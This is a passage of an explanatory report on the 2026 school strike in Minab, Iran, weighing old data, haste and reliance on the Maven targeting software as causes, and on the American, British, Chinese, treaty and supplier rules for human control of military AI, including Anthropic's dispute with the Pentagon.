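| Old data | Every reviewer saw only the false record and had no reason to doubt it. | Reviewers had recent images or the analyst's note and approved the target anyway. |
| Haste | Time stamps show very short reviews, and commanders dismissed the warnings to meet a deadline. | Reviewers had time to spare, or staff ignored the same warnings in slower campaigns. |
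| Reliance on AI | Staff skipped a check because they expected Maven to do it, or the site reached the first-day list only because of Maven's ranking. | People had already chosen the site for the first day, and checked it as they would have without Maven. |

Investigators could also check whether staff rechecked other old records. If staff in an earlier campaign without Maven rechecked most of their old records under similar time pressure, and staff in this war rechecked few, that would make reliance on the software a much more likely cause.

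Old data is currently the best-supported explanation, because officials described it to several news organisations within two weeks and later reports added detail. The evidence for haste is also good, since CNN's and Bloomberg's sources both described it. There is less evidence for reliance on AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the base had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. The account from Bloomberg's sources in September deserves more weight, because they knew the investigation directly and had seen more of its results. But officers who failed to check a target have an obvious reason to say they trusted the software, and Palantir has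 a reason to blame the data.

Another possibility is that the military used too little AI. Albergotti notes that image-recognition software could have compared old and new satellite photographs, and that even an internet search might have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster.

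### Does a mistake exclude a crime?

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), published less than a month after the strike, the legal scholar Bo argues that calling the attack a mistake does not rule out criminal responsibility. The precision strike was aimed at the school itself, so its destruction was not collateral damage from an attack on the base. She considers the use of old intelligence and the failure to verify the target serious breaches of the duty to take precautions. Such a breach is not in itself a war crime, but it can be evidence that the people responsible acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure was so plain and its result so foreseeable that they could hardly deny having at least consciously accepted the risk.

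That last step went further than the evidence available in March supported. An officer who never looked at a recent image may have been grossly careless without being aware of any particular danger. CNN's July report strengthened Bo's argument, because a commander who sets aside a warning knows that something may be wrong. But a commander can't tell from a warning that a record is old that the building is a school. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, a defence lawyer could say the commander knew only of a general risk, much like the commander in the bus example.

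The UN mission reached a conclusion close to Bo's. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it acted recklessly and knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

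Cooper gave Congress a different defence, saying that the school lay on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to Yeniçağ's Turkish news report *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. A nearby base would not have made the school a lawful target, and the UN experts found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

If AI did play a part, Bo thinks that would make the case harder to investigate but would not excuse anyone. Military planners choose which data the software uses and can require more recent images. Failing to require them would, in her view, itself breach the duty to take precautions.

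### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the US military's damage assessment indicated that American forces had hit the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. On 13 March Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it".

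The general submitted a report to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources said that Central Command then let only a handful of officers see the investigators' findings, even though they could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, a full review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

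In May, Cooper told senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions (The Intercept, 2026). Iran officially counted at least 2,362 civilians killed in American and Israeli strikes up to 7 April. In June, Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* carried an NBC report that the investigation's findings might be classified and never released. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he published them.

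In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers then told staff that it would not come out until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg story. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released it. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

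Outside researchers have published more than the Pentagon, with far less access. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) contrasts Airwars' public list of the dead with the Pentagon's silence. Open sources can reveal who was in the school and when the fence went up, but not what happened inside Central Command. By every published account, people approved the strike. The Pentagon has not said which commander approved it, whether he had seen the warnings about old data, or whether he would have chosen the same building without Maven.

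## What do governments and suppliers require of human control?

Several governments require human judgement over the use of autonomous weapons, but their rules rarely specify how much, and armed forces mostly check their own compliance. Many of the rules also leave out software, such as Maven, that only recommends targets.

### The American directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses weapons with autonomous functions. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack, so a commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, time and type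 of target in advance. Michael Horowitz, who presented the revision, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly by requiring approvals. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development. The policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again before it enters service, this time with the acquisition chief. They must verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that it attacks only within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. A substantial change to the algorithm or the intended targets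 requires new approvals.

In the farmhouse example, the weapon that searches an area for anything matching the profile of a command post would need these approvals because, under the directive, an operator who specifies only a general type of target has not selected a target. If an operator had picked the farmhouse and the weapon had only steered itself there, it would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

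Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems that shoot down incoming objects to defend staffed bases or crewed ships. A Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles would probably qualify, although Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on these waivers among the notable AI sections of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

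President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required it to review the directive every year. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *Смерть от тысячи порезов* (2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post report.

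Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rushed update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what he would do if it shortened testing or weakened human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved its own rules by July, though the committee's vote does not make them law. Tan would keep the directive's structure but tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse its categories.

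### An "AI-first" force

The Pentagon's AI strategy puts more weight on speed. A January 2026 memo announced that the department would become an "AI-first" force "from front to back" and told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

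The department still has the six tenets for responsible AI that it set out in a 2021 memo. They call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and unlike Directive 3000.09 they are not limited to weapons. But they are weaker than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the Government Accountability Office's October review, told reporters that the department had signalled it should implement the tenets, but that they were not an instruction.

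Her office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not match them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after it entered service. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, so their answers may improve. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because an army cannot tell that a system's error rate has risen if it does not monitor the system.

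Trump's June memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also makes commanders accountable at every level, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy, and the passage does not mention civilians near a target. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 recognises that relying on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, but according to NDTV it does not supply them.

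### Buying software without a gate for oversight

Most new military software has to go through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a Pentagon procedure for developing programs quickly and updating them often. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested whether the pathway's rules suit AI. They imagined a program called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human. They worked through the planning documents that the pathway would require for this program and for an ordinary flight-planning program.

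Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on five matters as explicit, partial or absent. They rated only testing as explicit, and only because they counted supplementary advice from the Pentagon's AI office. They rated human oversight as partial. The guidance contains principles about accountability and intended use, but no planning document has a dedicated section for them, and no review gate stops a program that lacks adequate oversight. The rules also do not clearly require a record linking each release to the data and model behind it. After a bad strike, the program's managers might therefore be unable to tell a software fault from data planted by an enemy.

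One person did all the rating in the study, and the programs were imaginary, so it cannot show what real teams do. A careful program manager could add her own gate, but nothing in the pathway would stop a manager under pressure to deliver from leaving oversight until later.

### Britain and China

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on "dependable" AI. It covers AI throughout the ministry, including software that only advises. Each major defence organisation must name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether its AI follows the ministry's five ethical principles. One principle requires clear human responsibility and a defined means of human control throughout a system's life. Projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people.

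Naming an officer addresses one cause of accountability gaps, that nobody was assigned to check. It does not guarantee a good check, because an officer who oversees AI for an entire service cannot examine individual targets. The ministry also supervises itself, although the senior officers report publicly, as in the UK government's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

China has published diplomatic positions but no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 for its own forces. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and requiring that all others stay under human control and be regulated. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, they operate entirely without human control, nobody can stop them after launch, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be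 banned, adding an off switch would be enough to avoid the ban. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so such a ban would restrict China very little.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's 174 parties to determine whether international law would forbid the use of each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own rules. No international body inspects the reviews, and states need not publish them.

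Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review programs that rank targets because they can be part of a method of warfare, even though they are not weapons in the ordinary sense. Her reading seems right where the software strongly affects whom an army attacks. If Maven puts a building on the first day's target list, that affects what happens to the building more than the choice of missile does.

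A review would catch only some problems, however. Maven is not unlawful in itself, and lawyers examining it before the war with Iran could have approved it without seeing the false record on the school in Minab. It would have been more useful for them to ask how the software handles old data, and to ask again after each major update.

American policy is moving towards quicker reviews, at least for defences against drones. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons and exempts non-weapon equipment, such as passive sensors, from extensive review (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Ten days may be enough to review a net that catches drones, but it is very little time to review software that has to distinguish an enemy drone from a friendly one or a light aircraft.

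### The talks in Geneva

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise to conduct legal reviews of new systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train people to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch systems off. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it includes decision support. But it is not legally binding, nobody checks whether states keep their promises, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

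Governments have sought stronger rules mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has drafted text that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase sensibly allows the amount of control to vary with the target and surroundings, but it is about as vague as the American "appropriate levels".

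Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that in January the group's chair moved the phrase from the draft's part on existing humanitarian law to its part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move could matter because a new duty, unlike existing law, would bind only states that accept the instrument. Some participants complained that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. Others objected to an exception that would let states develop prohibited weapons to train against them.

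The draft became weaker in September. According to a Washington Post report summarised by RTVI, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours on the last day of the session removing provisions. They cut requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that ethics be considered, and that a human check targets chosen by AI before an attack. The report relies on documents and three people who knew about the closed talks. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not answer the newspaper's questions.

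Some of what the diplomats reportedly removed resembles what Directive 3000.09 requires of American weapons. One plausible explanation is that the United States can rewrite or waive its own directive at will, but could not do that with a treaty.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A News reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. That majority was not enough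 in Geneva, where decisions require consensus and any party can block an agreement.

Supporters of a treaty want to act before autonomous weapons become too common to control. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The United States and Russia want more freedom to develop the technology, and both have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some American military leaders have said that their country may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In September Trump told the United Nations that his government rejected any global scheme to control AI.

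Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify. A software update could turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one overnight, and an inspector would see no difference, so a ban would probably not stop a state determined to cheat. But states also obey rules that nobody can fully verify, such as the ban on attacking civilians, and a treaty would at least give courts, suppliers and soldiers something to cite.

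Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum and write one among themselves, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 five European states announced they were leaving the mine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty without the main military powers could still discourage exports and stigmatise the weapons, but its members might abandon it when they felt threatened.

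### Nuclear weapons and the talks between China and the United States

Governments have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons. The American nuclear policy of 2022 requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform or execute it.

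The word "informing" extends the promise to work that precedes the final decision, such as checking warnings. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A promise that covers only the final decision would allow a state to automate his job, leaving its president to decide within minutes based on a warning that no human had checked. An early draft of the Political Declaration contained the broader promise, but the final version left it out. These pledges are also statements of policy, which a later government could withdraw.

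Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks contained such an agreement. In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control". If Bessent's version is accurate, the agreement would be broader than Directive 3000.09 because it would cover decisions in which AI only advises. But a human who approves a target after 20 seconds has also taken part, and neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

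### Rules for AI that only advises

| Rule | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon, and then without senior review | Pentagon officials |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Officers and officials in the British defence ministry |
| Article 36 | Disputed | Each state, for itself |
| Political Declaration | Yes, but the promises are not binding | Nobody |
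| Geneva draft | No, it concerns autonomous weapons | Undecided |
| American nuclear policy | Yes, if the software helps to inform a decision to use nuclear weapons | The American government |

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close part of this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Senior officials might then have to approve a program such as Maven before staff could use it. This definition is hard to limit, because maps, databases and weather forecasts also influence whom an army attacks. A workable limit would be to include only software that proposes or ranks particular targets. Headquarters would still need a rule on how long a reviewer must spend on each recommendation, because approving the software would not settle that.

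### What suppliers forbid

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

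The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order.

Trump's June memorandum extended the government's position to all suppliers. Companies must not be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how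 the government uses their products.

Other companies have accepted looser terms. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump acted against Anthropic. The agreement allows all lawful uses and bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so this limit may rule out very little. A new directive could also weaken it without changing the contract. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, which would make it harder to put them on a drone with no data link. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Google had dropped its general pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier.

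The main objection to Anthropic's position is that private contracts should not set military policy. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and commanders need to know that their software will keep working during an operation. The worry about reliability justifies a ban on remote shut-offs, but not punishing a company for terms it stated before the sale, because the government could have bought from another supplier. An engine maker may likewise refuse to approve its engine for a helicopter that is too heavy.

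The democratic objection is stronger, and it also applies to leaving the matter to the Pentagon. Contract terms are often secret, differ between companies and can change whenever the parties renegotiate. Congress could instead pass a law that binds every supplier and the armed forces.

Suppliers also have trouble enforcing their terms, as Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role in Iran suggests. Even if Anthropic could see every use of Claude, its ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop officers from having the model rank a thousand targets and then approving each one in seconds.
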